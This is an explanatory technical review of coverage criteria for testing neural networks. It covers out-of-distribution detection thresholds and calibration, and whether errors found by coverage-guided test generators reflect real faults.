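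The update rule can also reject the kind of test that a correlation measure ought to find. In the wheels and headlights example, consider a test suite that has produced the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each neuron has a variance of 0.25 and the covariance is also 0.25, so the layer scores 0.25. Adding the new combination (0, 1) lowers each variance to 0.22 and the covariance to 0.11, and the score falls to 0.17 because the formula counts a weaker correlation between the neurons as less coverage. Not every unusual combination lowers the score. Yuan and colleagues give an illustration in which a few outliers within the existing ranges raise the sum of the covariances from 13.2 to 13.4.

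Kim and colleagues have a related objection to adding up the entries of the matrix. They compare two layers, each with three neurons that have a variance of 4. In one layer, the first neuron has a covariance of 1 with the second, and the second has a covariance of 1 with the third. In the other, the first and third neurons have a covariance of 2, and the second is uncorrelated with both. The covariances differ, but the entries add up to 16 for each layer, so Neural Coverage is the same.

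They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which measures the volume that the activations spread over. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. It also handles the wheels and headlights better, because the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie on a line and have a determinant of 0, while adding (0, 1) raises it to 0.04. But the determinant is slower to compute, can still fall when a tester adds a test, and has no maximum, as the critics acknowledge. It is also zero whenever a neuron never changes or the layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests.

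Yuan and colleagues had already discussed the lack of a maximum score in their original paper. They did not try to set one because, they argued, nobody can yet eliminate a network's mistakes, and they advised developers to push the score as high as they can. But developers then have no way to interpret a score. The CIFAR-10 test set raised Neural Coverage by 1.03 on ResNet50 and by 403.95 on VGG16, and those numbers don't show which network it tested more thoroughly.

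Summing over layers also lets one layer dominate the score. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total on every network and dataset they tried. Activations are larger in some layers than in others, and dividing by m² probably adds to the imbalance. If the neurons in a layer are uncorrelated and each has variance v, the layer scores only v/m, so wide layers count for less. The critics recommend reporting each layer separately. This would show where the tests had an effect, but one suite might then score higher than another in some layers and lower in others.

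They also dispute the experiments on diversity. They argue that noisy copies of 100 images may look alike to a person but still produce varied activations in the network. They compared the average distribution of activations in the full test set with that of noisy copies, and found almost no difference when the 100 originals were a random sample. This seems like a weak counterexample, because a random sample of 100 images should have roughly the same averages as the full set, just as a poll of a few hundred people can match a country's average age without including most kinds of people.

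Kim and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second ranking. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a suite of adversarial images should have higher coverage than an ordinary test set because it causes more errors. Kim and colleagues reply that a suite of only edge cases might find many errors and still leave most of the network's normal behaviour untested. Finding errors and covering behaviour are different goals, so a suite that causes more errors should not necessarily have a higher coverage score.

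The critics do not object to the design of the search experiment, and they accept that Neural Coverage could be useful for guiding test generation. A search only has to check whether the latest image raised the score. It sets the order of the images as it runs and can stop when the time runs out.

### Coverage of the inputs themselves

All of these scores change when the network changes. Byun and colleagues avoid this with Manifold Combination Coverage (MCC), which measures how much of the input space a test suite covers. There are far too many combinations of pixels to count, and almost all of them look like static, so they train a separate network, a variational autoencoder, on the training images. Its encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Similar images get similar numbers.

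If the list has d numbers, Byun and colleagues divide the range of each into k parts containing equal shares of the training images. This creates kᵈ cells. Let q(x) be the list for image x, and b(q(x)) the cell it falls in. Then:

MCC(T, k, d) = |{b(q(x)) : x in T}| / kᵈ

They illustrate this with handwritten digits. Each image is encoded as two numbers, and the range of each number is divided into ten parts, which makes 100 cells. They tested a suite of 45 digits that deliberately contained no 2s or 6s, and it covered 34 cells. When the decoder turned points from the empty cells into images, some were 2s and 6s. A tester can therefore see what kind of test is missing, which they couldn't learn from an inactive neuron.

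The number of cells grows quickly. In their experiments, Byun and colleagues used seven numbers and divided the range of each into five or six parts. With five parts per number there are 78,125 cells, and a suite of 10,000 images can cover at most 12.8% of them.

They tested nine models, using three network designs for each of three tasks: classifying MNIST digits, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and steering a car. For each criterion, they went through a large pool of images in random order and selected those that raised coverage. The pools for digits and photographs included corrupted images and images from newer datasets. The table gives the range of results across the three networks for each task, with two settings of each criterion.

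| Errors among selected tests (%) | Random selection | Manifold Combination Coverage | Distance-based surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11–12 | 7–8 | 15–27 |
| Photographs | 11 | 11–12 | 11–18 |
| Steering | 16–17 | 31–65 | not applicable |

(One of the random figures for photographs appears in the paper as 1.1%, which is probably a misprint for 11.1%.)

Manifold coverage was worse than random selection on digits, about the same on photographs, and much better on steering. The steering pool came from separate recordings made in different conditions, so it differed from the training data in a natural way. Byun and colleagues suggest that criteria favouring novelty do well in that setting. This result is encouraging for testing under distribution shift, but all three networks used the same steering data, so their results are not three independent successes.

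The steering tests selected by manifold coverage also matched the training data's mix of steering angles more closely than random suites did. Byun and colleagues scored the match on a scale where 1 means identical. Random suites scored 0.64, and manifold coverage suites scored between 0.76 and 0.81. Dividing the input space by shares of the training data seems to have partly corrected a label shift in the pool.

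On all nine models, selecting the inputs the network was least certain about found more errors than selecting inputs by any coverage criterion alone.

The manifold score of a test suite doesn't depend on the tested model, so it stays the same when developers retrain the network, which they may do every day. With neuron coverage, they have to measure again after each change to the weights. Developers can also use the same autoencoder for all models trained on the same data, and they can assess a test suite before they have a model. However, training the autoencoder takes extra computation. The autoencoders in this experiment had 13 to 38 million parameters, while the tested networks had fewer than a million.

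The drawback of manifold coverage is that an excellent network and a broken one get the same score from the same tests. It also doesn't solve the problem of invalid inputs, because an encoder assigns a cell to any image, including a meaningless one.

### Removing unfamiliar inputs first

Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, adds a filter for this purpose. Her criterion, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), also uses a variational autoencoder. For each test, the procedure has five steps:

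1. An OOD detector examines the input and discards it if it looks too unlike the training data.
2. The encoder converts the remaining input to a list of numbers.
3. The tester ignores any numbers that hardly vary from one image to another, since they carry almost no information.
4. A second check discards the input if its list falls outside the part of the distribution that the tester wants to cover. Dola suggests that this might be 95% of the distribution for an ordinary system and 99.999% for a critical one.
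5. The tester divides the range of each number into p parts and records which combinations of parts the input covers, taking t numbers at a time.

The score is the number of combinations covered, divided by the number that are feasible:

IDC(T) = (t-way combinations covered by accepted inputs) / (feasible t-way combinations)

Taking only t numbers at a time leaves far fewer combinations to cover. With seven numbers, each divided into five parts, manifold coverage has 78,125 cells, and each image covers one. If t is 3, there are 35 ways to choose three of the seven numbers and 125 combinations for each choice, or 4,375 in total, and each image covers 35 of them. However, tests that reach full coverage may still miss a fault that appears only when four or more features coincide.

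The denominator leaves out combinations that are impossible within the chosen part of the distribution. The autoencoder's training pushes its lists of numbers towards a standard bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. When the lists are long, nearly all of that distribution lies in a thin shell around the centre, at a distance of about 10 if there are 100 numbers. A combination is impossible if it would put an image far inside or outside the shell. Dola counts the possible combinations with a constraint solver and uses the shell's symmetry to reduce the number of cases to check, from 1,000 to 220 with ten parts and t = 3.

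Dola tested the criterion on artificial images of simple shapes, whose features are known exactly. She compared adding a few images with new features to adding many images without them, and reports that coverage reflected the combinations of features present. She also reports that test suites with higher coverage tended to contain more inputs that caused errors, and that the choice of autoencoder made little difference.

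Full coverage may still be impossible. For clothing pictures, one of the numbers in Dola's autoencoder was rarely far from zero. She kept it because it carried enough information, but no real picture reached the outermost parts of its range, so some combinations in the denominator could not be covered.

*TEASMA* (2023), a paper on judging whether test suites are adequate, notes that criteria based on the network's internals count both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, whereas Input Distribution Coverage counts only in-distribution ones. This prevents a black rectangle or a double exposure from inflating the score, provided the out-of-distribution detector recognises it. But if the detector also rejects photographs taken in fog, the score won't show how well the tests cover fog, even if the car has to drive in it. The steering images that gave manifold coverage its best result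 came from unfamiliar recordings, and a strict filter might have removed many of them. How much of a distribution shift the tests can cover therefore depends on the detector threshold the tester chooses.

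## How is an out-of-distribution threshold set from training data?

Testers usually set an OOD threshold by running a detector on data they know to be in-distribution. The right threshold depends on how the detector computes its scores, which varies widely between detectors.

### Three ways to score an input

**Maximum softmax probability** uses the classifier's own confidence. The softmax function turns the last layer's numbers z, one for each class, into probabilities that add up to 1:

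p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over every class j

OOD score = −(the largest p(c))

If the outputs for three classes are 5, 2 and 1, the largest probability is 0.94 and the score is −0.94. If the outputs are 2, 1 and 1, the largest probability is 0.58 and the score is −0.58. The second score is higher, so the second input looks less like the training data.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that these probabilities are misleading on their own. A digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, and a randomly chosen noise image had a 90% chance of getting a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen digit. The score worked much less well for a network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text. A blog word had only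 a 61% chance of scoring higher than a newspaper word.

**Outlier Exposure** keeps the same score but changes the classifier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained the network on ordinary labelled images x and on a large set of unrelated images x′. For k classes, training minimises the average of:

−log p(y | x) + λ × (−(1/k) × Σ log p(c | x′)), summed over every class c

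The first part is small when the network is confident in the correct label y. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on the unrelated image. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. With ten classes, an ordinary image should then score close to −1, and an unrelated one close to −0.1.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the detector on kinds of images that it had not trained on. At a threshold that caught 95% of them, the original CIFAR-10 classifier also flagged 34.9% of ordinary images, while the retrained one flagged 9.5%. When the team retrained with noisy copies of images instead of unrelated images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. A detector trained on one kind of altered image may therefore miss others.

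**Reconstruction probability** doesn't involve the tested classifier at all. Dola and colleagues used it to judge which generated images were valid. They trained a variational autoencoder on the valid data. Its decoder outputs a bell curve for each pixel, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the reconstruction probability measures how well the original image fits those curves. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds a shoe badly, so the shoe gets a low probability. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into an OOD score:

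OOD score = Σ [(x(i) − μ(i))² / (2σ(i)²) + log σ(i)] + a constant, summed over every pixel i

Scores of this kind can rank out-of-distribution inputs above valid ones, and no threshold can correct that. Hendrycks and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, could rate pictures of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10's own images. Dola and colleagues therefore avoided CIFAR-10 as a valid dataset and worked with digits and house numbers.

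### The percentile method

The most common way to set a threshold needs only in-distribution data:

1. Score a set of inputs known to be in-distribution.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take a high percentile as the threshold. For the 99th percentile of 10,000 scores, this is the 9,900th.
4. Flag any new input with a higher score.

Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, brought this method into coverage-guided testing, using Outlier Exposure as the detector and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data's scores. If new in-distribution inputs score like the training data, the detector should wrongly flag about 1% of them.

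Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, many of a detector's flags can be wrong if few inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and the detector catches 80 of those. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, which is 99 false alarms. Only 80 of the 179 flags, or about 45%, are correct.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. The detector raises 99 false alarms and misses 20 out-of-distribution inputs, so it is right 98.8% of the time, slightly less often than a detector that never flags anything (99%). Hendrycks and Gimpel avoid accuracy for this reason, and point out that any threshold trades false alarms against misses.

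With the same threshold, a much larger share of flags is correct when OOD inputs are common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD and the detector caught 800, there would be only 90 false alarms, and about 90% of the flags would be correct. OOD inputs may well be about this common in a batch of heavily altered images, but they are probably much rarer for a camera in ordinary use.

### Using a dataset assumed to be invalid

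Dola and colleagues chose their threshold using a second dataset, whose images they assumed were all invalid. These images had to be the same size as the valid ones and show different categories. They used FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, for MNIST digits, and CIFAR-10 for SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs.

They scored both datasets, tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

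F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged images that are invalid, and recall is the share of invalid images that the detector flags. The F-measure is high only when both are high.

| Valid and invalid data | Valid images flagged | Invalid images missed | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | 0.3% | 1.42% | 0.99 |
| House numbers and CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 6.19% | 0.94 |

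Unlike the percentile method, this procedure estimates how many invalid images the detector misses. But the estimate applies only to the chosen invalid dataset, and the best threshold depends on the mix of valid and invalid images. The house-number test set has 26,032 images and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. If only one image in a hundred were invalid, the same threshold would have a precision of 28% and an F-measure of 0.43. A threshold that flagged fewer images would then probably be better.

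Clothing is also easy to tell apart from digits, so many thresholds would separate the two almost perfectly. The images that a coverage tool generates are harder to judge because they are partly unreadable digits. Dola and colleagues repeated the procedure with PixelCNN++, another generative model, and again reached an F-measure of 0.99 on digits and clothing. Yet the two models could give opposite results on generated tests. For one digit classifier, the autoencoder rejected less than 1% of the images from a generator called DLFuzz, while PixelCNN++ rejected them all.

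For photographs, it is hard to find a truly invalid dataset. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out*, inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets commonly used as OOD data for ImageNet. In one of these, Places, 59.5% of the images they could judge showed something from an ImageNet class. Its "hayfield" pictures, for example, contain hay, which is an ImageNet class. If a tester used Places as the invalid dataset, a threshold could get a higher F-measure by rejecting valid photographs.

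### Why held-out data are safer

Berend set the threshold using the training data, which can make it too low. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit those images, so the network is usually more confident about them than about new images from the same source.

Suppose that 99% of training images have a confidence above 0.95, and the tester sets the threshold at −0.95. If 4% of new in-distribution images have a confidence below 0.95, the detector flags 396 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs in the earlier example. If it still catches 80 OOD inputs, only 17% of its flags are correct. Even if it caught all 100, only 20% would be. The tester still believes that the false alarm rate is 1% and cannot discover the error from the training scores.

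*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) describes a detector that resembles boundary coverage but examines pairs of channels (a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the whole image). For each pair, the detector computes how strongly the two channels respond together, and repeats this for ten powers of the activations. It records the lowest and highest value of each correlation among the training images that the network assigned to each class. An image's score is the total amount by which its correlations fall outside the ranges for its predicted class.

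Every training image scores exactly zero because the ranges come from the training images, so any percentile of the training scores is also zero. But, as with boundary coverage, ordinary new images fall outside some of the ranges by chance. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a new image has about a 2 in 5,001 chance of setting a new high or low for any one correlation. A layer with 64 channels has 20,800 correlations across the ten powers, so a new image should fall outside about eight ranges on average in that layer alone. A threshold of zero would therefore flag nearly every new image. Sastry and Oore instead used the 95th percentile of the scores of test images, which the network had not trained on.

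Most detectors are less extreme, and the gap depends on how closely the network has fitted its training data. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, warn that small training sets can produce overfitted networks that are highly confident even about OOD inputs. They trained LeNet-5 on 500 digits and scored images by how evenly the network spread its probabilities. A picture of clothing had a 52% chance of scoring higher than a digit, hardly better than guessing. With 5,000 training digits, the chance rose to 79%.

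Berend does not report how many new, unaltered images exceeded the threshold, so we can't tell whether the actual false alarm rate was close to 1%. It would have been easy to check by setting aside some images before training and counting how many the detector flagged. A tester can also set the threshold from such images instead of the training images.

### The conformal rule

With held-out data, a small correction to the percentile method gives a mathematical guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the rule. Let n be the number of held-out calibration inputs and a the false alarm rate that the tester is willing to accept. Then:

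threshold = the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If new in-distribution inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the average false alarm rate is at most a. Inputs are exchangeable if every order of arrival is equally likely, as when they are random draws from the same source.

The proof starts by sorting the new input's score together with the n calibration scores. If the inputs are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the last n + 1 − k places, so the probability of a false alarm is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). The choice of k keeps this probability at or below a. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, k is 990, and the probability is 10/1,000, or 1%.

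The rule also shows when there are too few calibration inputs. With 50 inputs and a target of 1%, k is 51, but there are only 50 scores. The lowest rate that 50 inputs can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%.

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, explain why the argument fails for training data. The network's weights depend on the training inputs but not on the new one, so the training scores and the new score are not exchangeable. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a proof that if new in-distribution inputs tend to score higher than the training inputs, they look too unusual and false alarms exceed the target. The tester also has to keep the calibration inputs out of any later retraining and score them again whenever the network changes.

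When its assumption holds, the rule keeps the false alarm rate close to the target. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports simulations with 250 to 2,500 calibration inputs. For targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the observed false alarm rates were 0.6–1.1%, 4.9–5.2% and 9.9–10.4%.

### What "average" and "exchangeable" leave out

The guarantee applies to the false alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, so the rate for any one set may be above the target. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. The true false alarm rate exceeds 2% if none of the 99 inputs came from the highest-scoring 2% of in-distribution data, which has a probability of 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. With 999 inputs, the chance of exceeding 2% falls below 1%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal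 p-values* (2021) offers a stricter method whose guarantee holds with high probability for the actual calibration set, but it catches fewer outliers on average.

OOD inputs hidden in the calibration data cause the opposite problem by raising the threshold. Suppose that 9 of 999 calibration inputs are OOD and have the nine highest scores. The threshold, set at the 990th-lowest score, is then the highest in-distribution score. The false alarm rate drops to about 0.1%, but the higher threshold also lets more OOD inputs through. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses the general case.

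Contamination at this level is realistic. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) reports that 655 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set belong to none of its 1,000 classes, including a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". At least 1.3% of the set is therefore OOD, which is more than the 1% that a tester using the 99th percentile expects to flag.

Combining detectors can also push the false alarm rate above the target. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) describes a filter that accepts an input only if it passes three detectors, each with a 5% target. The guarantee covers each detector separately. If each flags exactly 5% of ordinary inputs, the combined rate could be from 5% to 15%, depending on how often they flag the same inputs.

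A detector that compares an input with its predicted class can exceed its target false alarm rate. Haroush and colleagues calibrate each class on images that truly belong to it, but the true class of a new image is unknown. If the detector uses the predicted class instead, a misclassified image may look unusual because the prediction is wrong. They prove that the false alarm rate is at most a × accuracy + (1 − accuracy), where a is the target rate. For a network with 95% accuracy and a target of 1%, this limit is just under 6%. The extra false alarms would be misclassified in-distribution images, which a tester wants to find. Haroush and colleagues also give a version that avoids this problem by flagging an image only if it looks unusual for every class.

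For coverage testing, the most serious limitation is the assumption of exchangeability. A rotated or darkened photograph is not a random draw from the source of the calibration data, even if anyone could still label it. The guarantee therefore does not bound how many valid altered images the detector will reject, or how many real photographs it will reject after a distribution shift. A detector calibrated on daytime scenes may flag far more than 1% of night scenes, including many that the car has to handle. The tester could add labelled night scenes to the calibration set, but only after deciding that night driving is part of the task.

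### How many OOD inputs do detectors catch?

Setting the threshold at a percentile of in-distribution scores cannot guarantee what share of OOD inputs a detector will catch, because those scores contain no information about OOD inputs. For example, if a detector gave every input a random score, the conformal rule would still hold the false alarm rate to 1%, but the detector would catch only about 1% of OOD inputs.

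Researchers therefore measure this share on OOD test sets. They often report FPR95, which has two meanings. Rozumnyi and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images pass, and report the percentage of OOD images that also pass. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD images, and report the percentage of in-distribution images it flags. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also sets its threshold from anomalous data, so both conventions are still in use. Of these two conventions, only the first sets the threshold at a percentile of in-distribution scores.

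Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, an ImageNet classifier with 91.5% accuracy. The table shows the best result on each of five OOD image sets, using thresholds that flag 5% of ordinary images.

| OOD images | Missed by the best detector (%) |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2 |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8 |
| NINCO, checked by hand for ImageNet objects | 16.9 |
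| ImageNet-OOD, from a larger version of ImageNet | 18.8 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, mislabelled ImageNet images | 65.0 |

At the same false alarm rate, the share of OOD images caught ranges from 35% to almost 99%. Even these figures are optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results, while a tester has to choose one in advance.

The mislabelled images were difficult for all eight supervised classifiers in the study. The lowest miss rate was 64.4%, for a network with 6.7 billion parameters. On six of the eight, the best detectors used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the training averages, accounting for covariances. NAC, a detector based on neuron activation coverage, was the best on one of the other two.

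Outlier Exposure also looks less impressive on larger images. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared it with maximum softmax probability on ResNet-18, again using a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images. "Near" OOD images are photographs of other classes, while "far" ones, such as textures or house numbers, differ more obviously. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's classes.

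| OOD images missed (%) | Maximum softmax probability | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.2 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.7 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.4 | 35.2 |

Berend used Outlier Exposure with MNIST and CIFAR-10. Outlier Exposure helps a lot on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet-200. Part of the gain on near out-of-distribution images may come from the choice of outliers, because the outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from Tiny ImageNet, and other Tiny ImageNet classes were among the near test images. Wan and colleagues' improved version still missed about half of the near images on ImageNet-200.

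Detectors do much better with information about the OOD classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text. They gave each model the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes along with a list of other names, and flagged images that matched the other names better. The best model missed 51% of the mislabelled images when a language model generated similar classes for the list, but only 6% when the list contained the images' true names. A tester would rarely have the true names, since that requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar things will turn up.

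Results on photographs may not carry over to other kinds of data at all. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. For every detector trained without labelled OOD examples, the median result was within 0.01 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. In a typical setting, a threshold at the 99th percentile would probably catch little more than 1% of the OOD materials.

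## Are the errors found by coverage-guided testing relevant to the model's task?

Some of these errors are irrelevant to the model's task, but the share varies widely with the tool that made the images and with who judges them. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) ask whether such errors are meaningful failures of the model or outliers that it cannot handle because it lacked the training data. An error can be both, because missing training data may itself be a fault, as with the vision model that was never trained on night scenes.

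### Filtering errors with an OOD detector

In a 2021 experiment, Berend tried to measure the share of irrelevant errors. Berend used LeNet-5 on MNIST digits and DenseNet-121, a much larger network, on CIFAR-10 photographs. The search applied eight kinds of alteration, including geometric and colour changes, to seed images from the training data. Berend counted the images collected with an ordinary coverage criterion, then those collected when the images also had to fall below the OOD threshold under Outlier Exposure.

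| | Errors, no filter | Errors, with filter | Correctly classified, no filter | Correctly classified, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, neuron coverage | 24,646 | 10,983 | 1,113 | 425 |
| CIFAR-10, k-multisection | 3,656 | 3,299 | 59,255 | 58,932 |
| MNIST, neuron coverage | 12,332 | 10,757 | 999 | 208 |
| MNIST, k-multisection | 2,395 | 2,210 | 16,370 | 16,413 |

On CIFAR-10, the filter cut the errors found with neuron coverage by 55.44%, but those found with k-multisection coverage by only 9.76%. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where the reductions were 12.77% and 7.72%.

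Berend attributes the gap to k-multisection coverage being finer-grained. That probably explains why the k-multisection search collected so many correctly classified images, since almost any altered photograph reaches a new section of some neuron's range. It is less clear why smaller sections would make the errors more familiar.

The testing tools may matter more than the coverage criteria. Berend took neuron coverage from DeepXplore and DeepTest (a similar tool for driving networks), and k-multisection coverage from DeepHunter. If Berend kept DeepHunter's limit on how much an image may change, the k-multisection search would have discarded the most distorted images under any criterion. This would fit the error rates on CIFAR-10, where errors made up 96% of the images collected with neuron coverage and 6% of those collected with k-multisection coverage. Running both criteria in one tool,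 with the same limits, would show whether the tool or the criterion explains the difference.

The number of correctly classified MNIST images rose slightly with the filter, from 16,370 to 16,413. A filter cannot add images to a fixed set, so the filtered and unfiltered searches must have run separately and produced different images. The 55.44% is therefore only an estimate of the share of errors that were out-of-distribution, and reductions of 8% or 10% could be partly due to chance.

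With neuron coverage on MNIST, the filter removed 79% of the images that LeNet-5 classified correctly but only 13% of its errors. Evidently, an image could exceed the threshold without being too unusual for the network to classify.

### How many generated inputs are invalid?

Dola and colleagues applied their autoencoder to the output of three test generators. DeepXplore alters the lighting, covers one patch of the image or covers many small patches. DLFuzz adds faint noise, calculated to raise coverage and cause an error. DeepConcolic solves for inputs that activate particular neurons, starting from a single image and running for up to 12 hours. These are the results for four digit classifiers:

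| Generator | Share of images the autoencoder rejected |
|---|---|
| DeepXplore, one patch | Over 90% on all four networks |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 94% and 63% on two networks, under 1% on the others |
| DeepXplore, many small patches | Under 1% on all four |
| DLFuzz | 36–46% on three networks, under 1% on the fourth |
| DeepConcolic | 100% |

The average of 42% across all generators and networks is therefore a poor guide to any one generator or network. With the lighting change alone, almost all of the images or almost none could be invalid, depending on the network, presumably because the search had to brighten or darken the digits much further to fool some networks than others.

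For house numbers, the autoencoder rejected 9–20% of DLFuzz's images, while PixelCNN++ rejected more than 60%.

Dola and colleagues also measured how much coverage the rejected images contributed. LeNet-4 shows how much this depends on the generator:

| Coverage of LeNet-4 (%) | Valid images | Invalid images | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, neuron coverage | 65.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepXplore, k-multisection | 7.1 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
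| DLFuzz, neuron coverage | 71.6 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| DLFuzz, k-multisection | 49.7 | 40.2 | 54.2 |

Invalid images supplied nearly all of DeepXplore's k-multisection coverage. But each neuron had 100 sections and an image can fill at most one of them, so as few as eight valid images could have produced the 7.1% coverage from valid images. DLFuzz produced more similar numbers of valid and invalid images, and its invalid images still filled 40.2% of the sections. This counts against Berend's explanation, because unfamiliar images raised the score even though the sections were small.

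Dola and colleagues found that, across eight networks and four criteria, invalid images covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. But a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid images. Without DeepConcolic, the figure falls to 59% (38 of 64), and in five of those 38 comparisons neither group covered anything. The invalid images inflated neuron coverage mostly on digits. On the house-number classifiers, adding them never raised neuron coverage by more than 0.6 percentage points.

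They then changed DeepXplore's search so that it also tried to keep the autoencoder's reconstruction probability high. From the same 200 seeds, the modified search found 29 valid errors in LeNet-1, where the original had found one. It produced 5.6 times as many valid inputs as the original on digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers, with neuron coverage at least as high. However, the same autoencoder was used both to guide the search and to decide which inputs were valid, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would recognise the images.

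### What happens when a search pushes coverage up?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised neuron coverage deliberately and looked at what else changed. They started with two standard methods for making adversarial images and added coverage as an extra goal. For one of the methods, the search looks for a change δ to the image that minimises:

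α × L + ‖δ‖ + λ × Σ D(l), summed over the chosen layers l

L is low when the network makes a mistake, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. D(l) measures how unevenly activation is spread over the neurons in layer l, so reducing it makes inactive neurons fire. α sets how much weight is given to causing an error, and λ sets how much is given to spreading the activations.

The team generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks that classified digits, classified CIFAR-10 photographs or steered a car. At a threshold of 0.2, neuron coverage was on average 17% higher than with the original images.

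The team calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that caused errors, one for each combination of network, threshold and attack method. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and 33 were negative. The correlation also varied widely between similar networks. Two classifiers of digits with the same basic architecture, one with five hidden layers and the other with ten, had correlations of −0.23 and 0.76 under the same attack and threshold.

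The attack succeeded on an average of 65% of images when λ was 0, 53% when λ was 1, and 35% when λ was 100,000. This does not mean that high coverage prevents errors, because any search is likely to do worse on its first goal when it is given a second. But if activating more neurons were a good way to find errors, adding that goal should have made the attack succeed more often.

Harel-Canada and colleagues scored how natural the CIFAR-10 and driving images were, using two measures from research on image generators. One of them, the Fréchet Inception Distance, uses a network trained on ImageNet to compare the features of the altered images with those of real ones. Of 64 correlations, 44 linked higher coverage to less natural images, and only one strongly supported the opposite. These measures are only a rough substitute for human judgement, but some of the images the team obtained by running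 DeepXplore and DeepTest were obviously unnatural. Many driving scenes had turned completely white and were still labelled with their original steering angles.

A separate experiment on digits started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised neuron coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's predictions were 8. Real 8s already activated more neurons than other digits at most thresholds, so the easiest way to raise coverage was apparently to give other digits the features of an 8. Hundreds of such errors may come from a single fault. In the main experiment, however, only 21 of 64 correlations linked higher coverage to less balanced predictions.

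Harel-Canada and colleagues also question neuron coverage as a goal. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture of a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons, so neuron coverage gives the tester no reason to also try a stop sign on an empty road.

### Does coverage find the errors, or does the search?

In 2018 and 2019, several papers took the errors found by coverage-guided tools as evidence that coverage reveals faults. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. A fine-grained criterion divides a network's possible behaviour into a huge number of small regions. Their preliminary experiments suggested that adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in this space, while natural examples are very sparse. If so, a search designed to cause errors will find them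 almost anywhere, including in uncovered regions. Finding more errors as coverage rises therefore does not show that the added coverage revealed them.

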